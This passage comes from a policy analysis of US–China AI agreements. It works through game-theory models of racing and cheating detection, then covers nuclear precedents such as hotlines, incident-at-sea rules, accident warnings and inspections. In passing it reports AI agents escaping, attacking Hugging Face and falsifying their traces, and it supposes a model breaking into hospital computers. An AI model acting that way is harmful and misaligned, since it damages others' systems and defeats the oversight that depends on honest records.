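|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best response to restraint is restraint, but mutual racing is still stable because neither state wants to be the only one holding back. Game theorists also call this the stag hunt, after hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability $q$, it expects $5q$ from restraint and $3q + (1-q)$ from racing, so restraint is at least as good once $q$ reaches one third. If being left behind were disastrous, with a payoff of −5 instead of 0, $q$ would have to reach three quarters. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore still need a good deal of evidence about each other before they restrain.

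Two states are in an assurance game if the expected loss from a shared disaster, $pL$, exceeds the sure gain from breaking a promise, $G$, and in a prisoner's dilemma if $G$ is larger. They may also disagree about $p$, the probability of disaster. With the same stakes, a government that puts the risk at 15 percent may prefer mutual restraint while a rival that puts it at 1 percent would rather cheat, so the first government can't count on its rival's restraint.

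OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) lists five things that make companies more likely to cooperate: trust that others will do the same, a large shared benefit, little harm to a company if another cheats, little advantage from cheating, and a large shared loss if safety fails. Trust corresponds to $q$, and the other four roughly to the four payoffs in the tables. The list was meant for companies, but it also helps sort commitments that states might make.

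Incident notification looks like an assurance game, since a state gains little by staying silent if its rival reports. An exchange of test methods is similar, although a side with weak tests may be tempted to take more than it gives. Security for model weights and human control over nuclear launch hardly depend on reciprocity, because each government has reasons to want them at home whatever its rival does.

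The broader promise on military force is closer to a prisoner's dilemma if automated weapons win battles. Common limits on development and a verified halt are also closer to one, at least for a government that believes a lead in AI would be decisive and does not much fear the AI that lies beyond the limit. Certification instead changes the payoffs. OpenAI gives the example of USB connectors, where a manufacturer that departs from the standard gains little because its product no longer fits most devices. Barring uncertified AI from a large market is meant to make cheating on safety similarly unprofitable.

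### How long cheating can go unseen

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both sides race, but states deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to cheating later. Fearon illustrates this with spy satellites, which neither side shoots down because the other could retaliate in kind.

Let $T$ be what a state gets in each period while it cheats and its rival complies, $R$ what it gets when both comply, and $P$ what it gets when both race. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next period compared with the present one. Suppose that cheating goes unseen for $k$ periods and that the rival then races for ever. A state that always complies gets $R$ in every period, which is worth

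$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}.$$

A state that cheats gets $T$ for $k$ periods and $P$ from then on, which is worth

$$\frac{T(1-\delta^k) + \delta^k P}{1-\delta}.$$

Compliance is at least as good when $R \ge T(1-\delta^k) + \delta^k P$, which rearranges to

$$\delta^k \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The numerator is the gain per period from cheating undetected, and the denominator is how much the cheater's payoff per period falls once its rival finds out. With the payoffs from the first table, $T=5$, $R=3$ and $P=1$, the right-hand side is 0.5. At $\delta = 0.9$ the agreement can hold even if cheating goes undetected for up to six periods, since $0.9^6$ is about 0.53 and $0.9^7$ about 0.48. At $\delta = 0.7$ it can hold only if cheating is detected after one period.

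Raising $T$ to 20 represents a lead that might decide the whole contest. The threshold becomes 17/19, or about 0.895, so even a patient state with $\delta = 0.9$ will comply only if its rival would discover cheating after one period.

| Gain from cheating, $T$ | Weight on the next period, $\delta$ | Threshold for $\delta^k$ | Longest lag the agreement survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
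| 5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 1 period |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.895 | 1 period |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.895 | None |

The margin in the third row is very thin. At $\delta = 0.9$, any $T$ above 21 makes cheating worthwhile even if the rival finds out after one period.

In AI, $\delta$ may be low even if governments are patient, because it also includes the chance that there will be a next period in which to punish anyone. With $T=5$, a government that gives the next period a weight of 0.97 for reasons of patience alone would keep an agreement in which cheating could go unseen for 22 periods. If it also thinks there is a 10 percent chance in each period that somebody wins the race, its effective $\delta$ falls to about 0.87 and the tolerable lag to five periods. If a cheater can win the race before anyone notices, no punishment follows, however patient the governments are. Detection therefore has to take less time than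 winning, and how fast it could be in practice is a question for the technical studies.

Inspectors might also catch cheating by luck rather than after a fixed delay. If they have a probability $d$ of catching it in each period, the condition becomes

$$\delta d (R-P) \ge (1-\delta)(T-R).$$

At $\delta = 0.9$, an 11 percent chance of detection per period is enough when $T = 5$, but about 94 percent is needed when $T = 20$. *Who's Driving?* (Young 2025), which models competition between states and laboratories, assumes that an audit catches a cheat 80 percent of the time. Even with an audit in every period, that rate would be too low when a decisive lead is at stake, though it would be more than enough in the ordinary dilemma. The 80 percent figure is not a measurement, and Young's proof that cooperation can last relies on a theorem for games in which everyone sees every move.

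These conditions show when an agreement can hold, but they don't guarantee that it will. If two states each expect the other to race forever, both will race at any value of $\delta$. The threat of permanent racing is also somewhat hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt the state that was cheated too. A state caught cheating will offer a fresh start, and if it expects the other side to accept, the threat deters it less.

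### Trading knowledge for restraint

The formula treats the two states as equals whose positions never change. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a paper marked as preliminary, instead models a leader and a laggard who build up knowledge over time. In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both sides. Each discovery has some chance of yielding "transformative AI", which gives its owner a lasting benefit and the other side a lasting loss. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take.

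In one game-theory model, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares one older piece of knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The leader is guaranteed to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets technology without paying to develop it, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

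Whether the two sides accept the deal depends on the gap between them. When ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, a large enough gap prevents the race, because the laggard either takes the deal or gives up without one. When the benefits are larger and the stakes of the breakthrough are high, the gap has to be neither too small nor too large. In one worked case, the deal is possible only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead, because with a lead of one the laggard would rather try to overtake, and with a lead of three or more the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, no gap makes the deal possible.

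Higher stakes can make this kind of deal easier. In the same worked case, Stafford and Trager reduced the loss for coming second from 4 to 1. The deal then failed at every gap, because the leader was no longer afraid enough of losing to share anything.

They also compare sharing knowledge with paying the laggard to stay out. Payment leaves the laggard further behind each year, until it can no longer threaten to race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this may refuse the money at the start. Shared knowledge preserves the laggard's ability to return to the race, so the leader continues to have a reason to keep its side of the deal. For some parameter values in the model, though, payment works where sharing does not.

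Deals remain possible without perfect monitoring, but for a narrower range of values. This holds in one extension where the laggard can do research in secret and in another where the leader can hide its discoveries. A laggard may forgo secret research if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely, since it would be spending resources on knowledge that it will receive anyway.

This resembles the proposals that offer access to chips in return for accepting safeguards, and it suggests why Washington resists them. A leader that thinks it is comfortably ahead has little to gain from such a deal. Trump's remark that the leading side does not open up to the other roughly matches the model's prediction for a wide gap. But nobody can say whether an American lead of seven months corresponds to one discovery, two or three, because the model does not specify how long a discovery takes. The laggard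 also has to accept that its rival will reach the breakthrough first, and the model assumes that the damage from this is fixed. A government in Beijing that feared an open-ended American advantage would probably disagree. Stafford and Trager leave out war, sabotage and additional competitors, and say that their analysis does not support firm policy conclusions.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

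Under most of the narrow commitments, each side would learn more about the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this can increase the danger. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, and a team's score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much each team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

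Consider two teams with an enmity of 1 and $\mu = 2$, which makes differences in capability fairly important compared with cutting corners. From the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster is:

- zero if neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself;
- 33 percent if each knows only its own capability;
- 42 percent if both know both.

The increase comes from close races. When capabilities are public, the leading team can take precautions only up to the point where the second team would find it worthwhile to compete. At an enmity of 1, that safety level equals the gap in capability. A gap of 0.1 means a safety level of 0.1 and a 90 percent chance of disaster, while a gap of 1 or more allows full precautions. When a team knows only its own capability, it takes risks if that capability is low, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak as well.

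When the teams are less hostile and capability matters little, however, knowing each other's capability can reduce the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu = 0.5$, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when both know both. The risk is lowest, at 50 percent, when neither team knows either capability, but a laboratory can hardly avoid knowing its own.

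Stafford and Trager object that this result depends on two assumptions. The teams choose only once, so none of them can punish another for a breach it discovers. They also know exactly what they must do to outdo each other, while real developers do not yet know which steps lead to transformative AI. In a repeated game, an agreement requires some information about the other side.

Both arguments can be right if they concern different information. To enforce a promise, a state needs to know whether its rival is keeping it, but not always how close the rival is to winning. An accident notice that lists servers and passwords but leaves out the model's abilities reveals little about who is ahead. Published perplexity scores are more of a problem, because the number that shows whether a laboratory has stopped at the limit also shows how far its competitors are behind.

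### How many sign, and on whose terms

Two parties can punish each other fairly easily, but when there are many, each is tempted to leave the burden to the others. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this problem with two models. In one, the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on each other. The other is a repeated game that allows only punishments the parties would not later prefer to renegotiate away, so it does not rely on the doubtful threat of permanent racing. In both models, when many countries share the resource, agreements can achieve little more than countries would without them.

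Self-enforcing agreements tend to attract few members or ask little of them, as a simple example shows. Suppose that 100 countries share a resource, and that each country that restrains its use loses 2.5 but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If three countries restrain themselves, each gains 3 and loses 2.5. If one left, the other two would each be losing 2.5 for a benefit of 2, so they would stop too, and the country that left would lose its net gain. All three therefore stay. In a group of four, however, a member could leave and still enjoy a benefit of 3 while giving up nothing, because the remaining three would carry on. The agreement is stable only with three members, and it achieves about 3 percent of what all 100 could gain together. Attracting many more would require terms so easy that no country gains by leaving, and such terms may not change much.

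A deal between Washington and Beijing avoids this problem for now, but if frontier models become cheap enough for twenty countries to train, the calculation will be closer to the one in the example. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) also bears on the choice between narrow promises and a treaty. It argues that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, and that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. It recommends breaking the problem into separate but linked agreements.

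States also have to agree on terms before they can enforce anything. When they expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have less reason to cheat, because they have more cooperation to lose. But Fearon points out that they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because the side that wins them will benefit for longer.

He models the negotiation as a contest of endurance between two possible deals, each favouring one state. Let $x-y$ be the difference between a state's better and worse deal, $c_1$ and $c_2$ what the two states lose per year without any agreement, and $r$ the yearly rate at which they discount the future. If they do not settle at once, the average wait is

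$$\frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\,]}.$$

In his numerical example, $x-y$ is 1, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and the discount rate $r$ is 10 percent. The average wait for a deal is then one year, and the two sides agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. If they care more about the future, with a discount rate of 5 percent, the average wait doubles to two years. If each loses only 1 a year without a deal, the average wait at the original discount rate is five years.

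The formula gives some support to starting with narrow promises. The level of a common limit on AI could decide who leads for a generation, so both sides have good reason to wait for better terms. The wording of an accident notice matters much less. If the two deals differ by 0.1 and everything else is as in Fearon's example, the average wait is about a month. Expiry dates might also speed up agreement, since bad terms are easier to accept for three years than for ever. But a shorter agreement gives each side less to lose by cheating near the end.

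The side that suffers less without a deal can hold out longer and tends to get its way. But Fearon also finds that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms has more reason to break them, so a leader should be careful with this advantage. His model allows only two possible deals, and he concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer about delay when negotiators can propose intermediate compromises.

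Fearon also clarifies the worry that one side will gain more than the other. If a state fears that its rival will use a larger share of the benefits to threaten it later, better terms today may not help, because the rival cannot commit now to restraint once it is stronger. The same problem affects any deal that leaves only one country with transformative AI.

### Promises that ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with their international agreements and have done so with little attention to enforcement. But they reject the conclusion that enforcement therefore matters little. States choose what to promise, and they often promise what they would have done anyway, so a good record of keeping easy promises is weak evidence that they would keep hard ones.

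Fearon notices a similar bias in studies of negotiations. If governments think they could never enforce an agreement, they don't bargain seriously. They discuss monitoring, sign something vague or stay away. Scholars who study serious negotiations will find little fear of cheating, because the cases where governments feared it most never reached that stage.

A smaller commitment is more robust only if the temptation to cheat, $T-R$, shrinks by a larger proportion than the gain from mutual compliance, $R-P$. If both fall by half, the threshold in the lag formula does not change. Suppose that accident reporting offers a fifth of the mutual gain in the earlier example and a twentieth of the temptation, so that $P=1$, $R=1.4$ and $T=1.5$. At $\delta = 0.9$, the formula gives a rough estimate that the commitment can survive cheating that goes unseen for 15 periods instead of six, though the states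 give up four fifths of the mutual gain.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), whose view Downs and colleagues were disputing, explain the good compliance record differently in *On Compliance*. They argue that governments would not spend so much time preparing and negotiating treaties if they did not expect treaties to constrain them and the other parties. States often fall short without having made a calculated decision to cheat, because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to do what they promised, or circumstances have changed. In their view, the remedy is clearer wording and practical help rather than punishment, and a treaty needs acceptable rather than perfect compliance.

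Their account fits accident reporting well. Nothing on the public record suggests that the US government was hiding the Medicare breach from Australia, and clear reporting rules would do more to prevent such a delay than a threat of retaliation would. It fits a cap on training much less well, because a state may gain a great deal by deliberately breaking the rule. Downs and colleagues have the better argument about commitments of that kind, and a good record of reporting accidents would not be evidence that either country would obey a limit on training.

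Their objection is weaker in an assurance game. A government's promise to do what it already wants to do may not change its own behaviour, but it can change its rival's. In the game above, where the threshold is one third, the rival changes course if the promise raises its estimate of $q$ from a quarter to a half. The nuclear, aviation and financial cases should therefore be judged by whether an agreement changed what anyone did, including the other side, which a high rate of compliance does not show.

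### What the models cannot settle

The theory's largest gap is that it doesn't tell us what the payoffs are. Fearon complains that when scholars match real cases to small games, most of the substance of their analysis lies in deciding what each state wants and what counts as cheating, and the theory gives no guidance on either. AI is an extreme case of this problem. The rivals can tolerate six periods of undetected cheating if $T=5$ but only one if $T=20$, and no experiment will reveal which value is closer to what a superintelligent system would be worth. Nobody can observe what Xi or Trump privately believes about the risk, either.

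The models also treat each state as a single player that knows what it is doing, which is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face incident. If an escaped agent can be mistaken for a deliberate breach, a rule of permanent retaliation will eventually punish an innocent party. With a 5 percent chance of such a false alarm in each period, an agreement under that rule would last 20 periods on average even if nobody cheated. Milder punishments would let the agreement recover from mistakes, but they would also deter deliberate cheating less. How severe the punishment should be depends on how often accidents happen and how well investigators can tell them from attacks, and no model of the AI race provides those figures.

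## Nuclear precedents: hotlines, accident warnings, supplier groups and inspections

Nuclear history shows how two hostile governments handled narrow and broad promises, though it can't supply the missing figures for AI. Between 1963 and 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a telegraph line, rules for warships that met at sea, and warnings about reactor accidents. They also brought most of the world into a treaty with inspectors. In each case, the main question is whether anyone behaved differently afterwards.

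### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) recounts that Kennedy's advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended. A 1958 proposal for a direct link had failed, but two months after the crisis Washington proposed one again. Moscow accepted in April 1963, and in June the two governments signed their first bilateral arms control agreement, which established the link. It opened on 30 August.

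The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) commits the US and Soviet governments to keep their ends of the hotline working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to their leaders. Washington writes in English and Moscow in Russian, and in 1963 each gave the other the teletype machines to print its messages. Neither side has to reply or tell the truth. The agreement needs no inspectors because operators exchange test messages around the clock, so either side would notice a dead line at once.

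During the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967, the Americans used the Moscow-Washington hotline to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that could have looked hostile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. But on 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless the war stopped within hours. In response, President Lyndon Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller counts twenty messages during the war and concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at one critical moment. Henry Kissinger later recalled using it in 1971 to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow over the war between India and Pakistan. Simon and Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, judge it a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, especially when ordinary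 diplomacy can't match its speed.

Nobody can show that the hotline prevented a war. It seems to have been most useful for passing on facts that the other side could check, such as where a fleet was going. An AI incident notice would do the same. In 1971 the two governments extended this use by agreeing to send warnings over the line about missile launches and other military activities that might be misunderstood. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, call the bilateral agreements to announce launches in advance durable and successful, at a time when the United States and Russia have no arms control between them for the first time since 1972. The agreements have surely lasted partly because announcing a test is a much smaller concession than giving up missiles.

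### Rules for warships

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships were bumping each other, and aircraft were making mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes at an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement requires ships to keep a safe distance and forbids them to simulate attacks, aim objects at the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges. Aircraft must not perform aerobatics over ships. Each navy reports violations through the other's naval attaché, and delegations meet once a year to review them.

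Within two years the number of incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40, according to figures from a retired American admiral cited in Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012). During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Relations were improving generally in those years, so the agreement doesn't fully explain this record. The annual meetings provide better evidence of its effect. The US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1983 that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The US Navy had also changed how its planes approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. Lehman was not a neutral judge, but in these cases each navy changed its conduct rather than promising to do what it was already doing.

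The meetings also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules eight times around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing their exercises. The head of the Navy considered postponing the annual review. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), a Pentagon legal adviser argued that the review was the place to seek redress, and that a postponement might let Moscow claim a breach and reopen the terms. The delegation went, but declined the usual lavish entertainment. The two navies were still holding the review in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018).

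Secrecy made it easier to admit violations. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a rubber stamp that restricted papers to American and Soviet readers, and a meeting at which a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and would be punished. Governments would probably find it harder to make such admissions about AI if the notices became public.

However, the agreement has not kept up with the use of drones. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone over the Black Sea. CNAS (2024), an American defence think tank, points out that this would have been a violation if the drone had carried a crew. A definition of an AI incident will probably become outdated at least as fast.

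### When Beijing doesn't answer

Washington and Beijing copied much of the naval agreement. They set up annual consultations on maritime safety in 1998 and adopted rules of behaviour for encounters at sea in 2014, but dangerous encounters continued. The U.S. Naval Institute article traces this partly to a legal dispute, since China claims more control over waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast than the United States accepts. Pedrozo adds that most of the ships harassing American vessels between 2005 and 2009 belonged to Chinese civilian agencies, which an agreement between navies would not cover. In 2009 two cargo ships acting for the Chinese government stopped in front of the USNS *Impeccable*.

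China has also refused to talk in several crises. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on Hainan Island. For hours, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls, and China held the crew for eleven days. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues, including the one on maritime safety. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

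The equipment was already in place when contact failed in 2022 and 2023. The two countries had agreed on a presidential hotline in 1998, nearly three decades after an American official first recommended one and predicted that the Chinese "could easily accept this proposal". The U.S. Naval Institute article suggests that contact failed because an agreement signed only by the defence ministry does not bind China's central leadership, which has repeatedly ordered the ministry to break off contact, usually over Taiwan. If Beijing treats a conversation as a favour it can withdraw, the hotline will tend to fail when relations are worst.

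This is a serious weakness for the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed in September 2026, though it can be partly fixed. A written notice to a staffed office informs the receiver even if no minister wants to talk, and the original Moscow hotline carried text. Routine use at a lower level also helps. Miller cites press reports that a line between American and Russian air operations centres, set up to keep their aircraft apart over Syria, was used as often as ten or twelve times a day. Technical staff who exchange minor AI warnings every month would be more likely to answer a major one. But if Chinese leaders think an intrusion was deliberate, they may forbid the staff to reply, and the sender would lose the chance to compare logs.

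### Warnings after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, a Swedish power station detected the fallout before Moscow had said anything. Moscow's delay of nearly three days angered many Western governments. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safeguards and safety, decided to have government experts draft a convention on accident warnings, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). States adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later. The Los Angeles Times (1986) called four months an unusually short time for such an agreement.

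The drafters were quick partly because they left open the hardest question, which was how serious a release must be before a state has to report it. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies when an accident has caused, or may cause, a release across a border "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government concerned must then tell the states that may be affected at once, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. But the text gives no deadline in hours and no radiation level above which a release is significant, so the country that had the accident makes the first judgement about its significance. The convention also excludes nuclear weapons, although the five states that had them, China included, separately pledged to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect a neighbour.

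No inspector checks whether governments comply with the duty to notify, but monitoring stations in other countries can detect some releases. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, and their readings pointed to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant in that region was the source, and no government has accepted responsibility for the release. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government could argue that the duty to notify never arose.

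The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* counts 136 parties to the convention, but a long list of members is weak evidence that a government will report an embarrassing accident. The precedent suggests that states could write an AI equivalent within months of a sufficiently bad shock. But if an AI convention with the 1986 wording had been in force, an American official could have decided in good faith that the Medicare breach, which involved few non-public files and no patient records, was not significant for Australia. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's draft list of AI incidents, with its 72-hour deadline for companies, is an improvement in this respect.

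### Suppliers and operators

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, allow members to export listed equipment only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on it and promises not to use it for nuclear explosives. They also call for restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences. They are not a treaty, and no outsider inspects the exporters.

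The suppliers were in something like an assurance game, because a country that refuses a dangerous sale loses the business without preventing the sale if a competitor makes it instead. France joined the group although it had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it dropped planned sales of plutonium plants to South Korea and later to Pakistan, though American pressure strongly influenced both decisions. Pakistan still bought parts for its uranium centrifuges individually from European firms. In 2008 the group exempted India itself from its main export condition at Washington's urging.

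Both superpowers were nuclear suppliers in 1975, and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. In AI, by contrast, the United States restricts chip exports in order to slow China, so China is the target of the controls, not a fellow member. A closer parallel would be an agreement between the two countries to keep dangerous model weights away from third parties.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent after the accident, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. One company's mistakes had hurt every operator of nuclear power stations, and by December the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. It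 grades the plants and keeps the grades largely confidential, but executives learn how they compare with their peers, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

In 1989, after Chernobyl, operators from East and West founded a worldwide counterpart to INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, writes in the Los Angeles Times that WANO helps review nearly every reactor in the world. He credits INPO with making American plants safer and more profitable. His position gives him some reason to think well of INPO, and regulation also became stricter in the same years.

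Peer review was also easier for power companies than it would be for AI developers. Most American utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their own territory, so they could show a visitor how to run a control room without losing customers. Victor concedes that few AI firms will want to lend out key employees or let their intellectual property leak. In Live Science, Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath argues that industry review works only when a public authority backs it, and he wants the state to be the enforcer in the background. No such authority has jurisdiction over both American and Chinese laboratories.

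### The treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and in return they got access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty was comprehensive for these countries but not for the main rivals, because the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 kept theirs and promised only to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith.

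In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear materials and activities everywhere, including in the United States and the Soviet Union. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Moscow rejected this Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. In the study's account, the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the weapon from spreading. On that reading, the treaty rested on mutual self-interest as much as the hotline did.

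The IAEA was founded in 1957, before the NPT, and its inspections began on a small scale. Its first safeguards rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors that a state had agreed to place under them. The agency extended the rules to large reactors and fuel plants over the next few years. Under the NPT, inspectors began to check all the nuclear material declared by members without nuclear weapons. They compare each state's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved anything between visits.

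The agency also set targets for how quickly it should detect missing material. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect a loss within about a month if the material can go into a weapon without further irradiation or enrichment, and within a year for low-enriched uranium, which a cheat would need longer to make usable. These targets put numbers on the game-theoretic condition that cheating must be detected before it succeeds, but nobody has comparable numbers for AI.

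Iraq exposed the largest gap in inspections. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly found its declared material in order while it ran a large secret enrichment programme, partly in uninspected buildings at a site they visited. UN inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Nuclear Suppliers Group then extended its controls to equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. In 1997 the IAEA's board responded to the discovery by approving an Additional Protocol, under which states declare more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. States can decline the protocol, but more than 140 have brought it into force.

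In North Korea, inspectors did catch the cheating when their samples in 1992 showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. Better monitoring would have exposed Iraq earlier, but North Korea was willing to accept the consequences of being caught, and a government that expected AI to give it a decisive lead might be too.

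### Whether the narrow arrangements needed the treaty

The hotline was running five years before the NPT opened for signature, and the naval agreement never depended on the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel have stayed outside the NPT but belong to the convention on accident warnings. These arrangements needed some permanent staff, such as the IAEA officials who pass on accident notices. The Nuclear Suppliers Group depends more heavily on the IAEA's inspectors, since without them its members could refuse a sale but could not attach conditions to it that anyone would check. France's case suggests that a supplier could rely on those inspectors without having joined the NPT.

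But the narrow arrangements did not limit the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the naval agreement did not directly affect the size of either side's forces, and the same is true of the hotline and the accident convention. Between 1963 and 1986 the combined American and Soviet arsenals roughly doubled, to more than 60,000 warheads, and the NPT did not stop that either. The cuts came from separate American-Soviet treaties in 1987 and 1991, which let each side inspect the other's bases. Those treaties are closer precedents for a limit on frontier AI, but they came about a quarter of a century after the hotline. By then officials had years of practice in talking to each other, which may have helped, though Mikhail Gorbachev's change of policy probably mattered much more.

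In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a bomb explain part of the difference, but a hotline and a few export guidelines probably would not have achieved as much without a general nonproliferation pledge and inspectors to check compliance.

### Uranium, chips and software

Critics object that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for any of these precedents to apply. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and enriching it takes a large plant. Stolen uranium leaves a measurable shortfall, but a thief can copy model weights without removing the original. Private firms build AI, while governments ran the early nuclear programmes. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found these differences throughout the literature, along with the speed of AI progress and the lack of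 any agreement on the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

She replies that an analogy can be useful without supplying a template. In her view, researchers can draw on it for a vocabulary of strategy, take warning from plans such as Baruch's, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. That is reasonable, but her method favours this conclusion. She included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so writers who thought the comparison worthless were unlikely to be included.

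A more direct reply is that chips are physical even if software isn't. Hatz cites a study by Baker, who argues that checking AI could become no harder than problems nuclear arms control has handled, if inspectors concentrated on hardware and prepared the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, whom she also cites, would control chips much as governments control fissile material, but they accept that chips emit no radiation to detect and that a release of trained weights has no real nuclear parallel. Once the weights are released, it is too late to control them by counting the chips used for training. Belfield makes a similar case based on the small number of chip suppliers, but says it would weaken if algorithms became much more efficient or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

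The objection is also much weaker against the narrow arrangements than against the treaty. A government can report that a model has broken into a hospital's computers without knowing how many copies of it exist. The 1986 convention already covers privately owned facilities, since it applies to accidents at facilities of any "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction. But governments lack a reliable way to learn of AI accidents. Unlike radioactive fallout, AI agents can falsify the traces they leave, as OpenAI's agents reportedly did when they attacked Hugging Face.

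The lack of agreement about the danger may be harder to overcome. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, the suppliers' meetings followed India's nuclear test, INPO followed Three Mile Island, and the convention on accident warnings followed Chernobyl. Victor doubts that any AI incident so far has been bad enough to inspire serious self-regulation, let alone an agreement between rivals. Governments that wait for a bad enough incident are assuming that it will be as survivable as these nuclear events were.

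## Aviation precedents: common safety rules as the price of flying abroad

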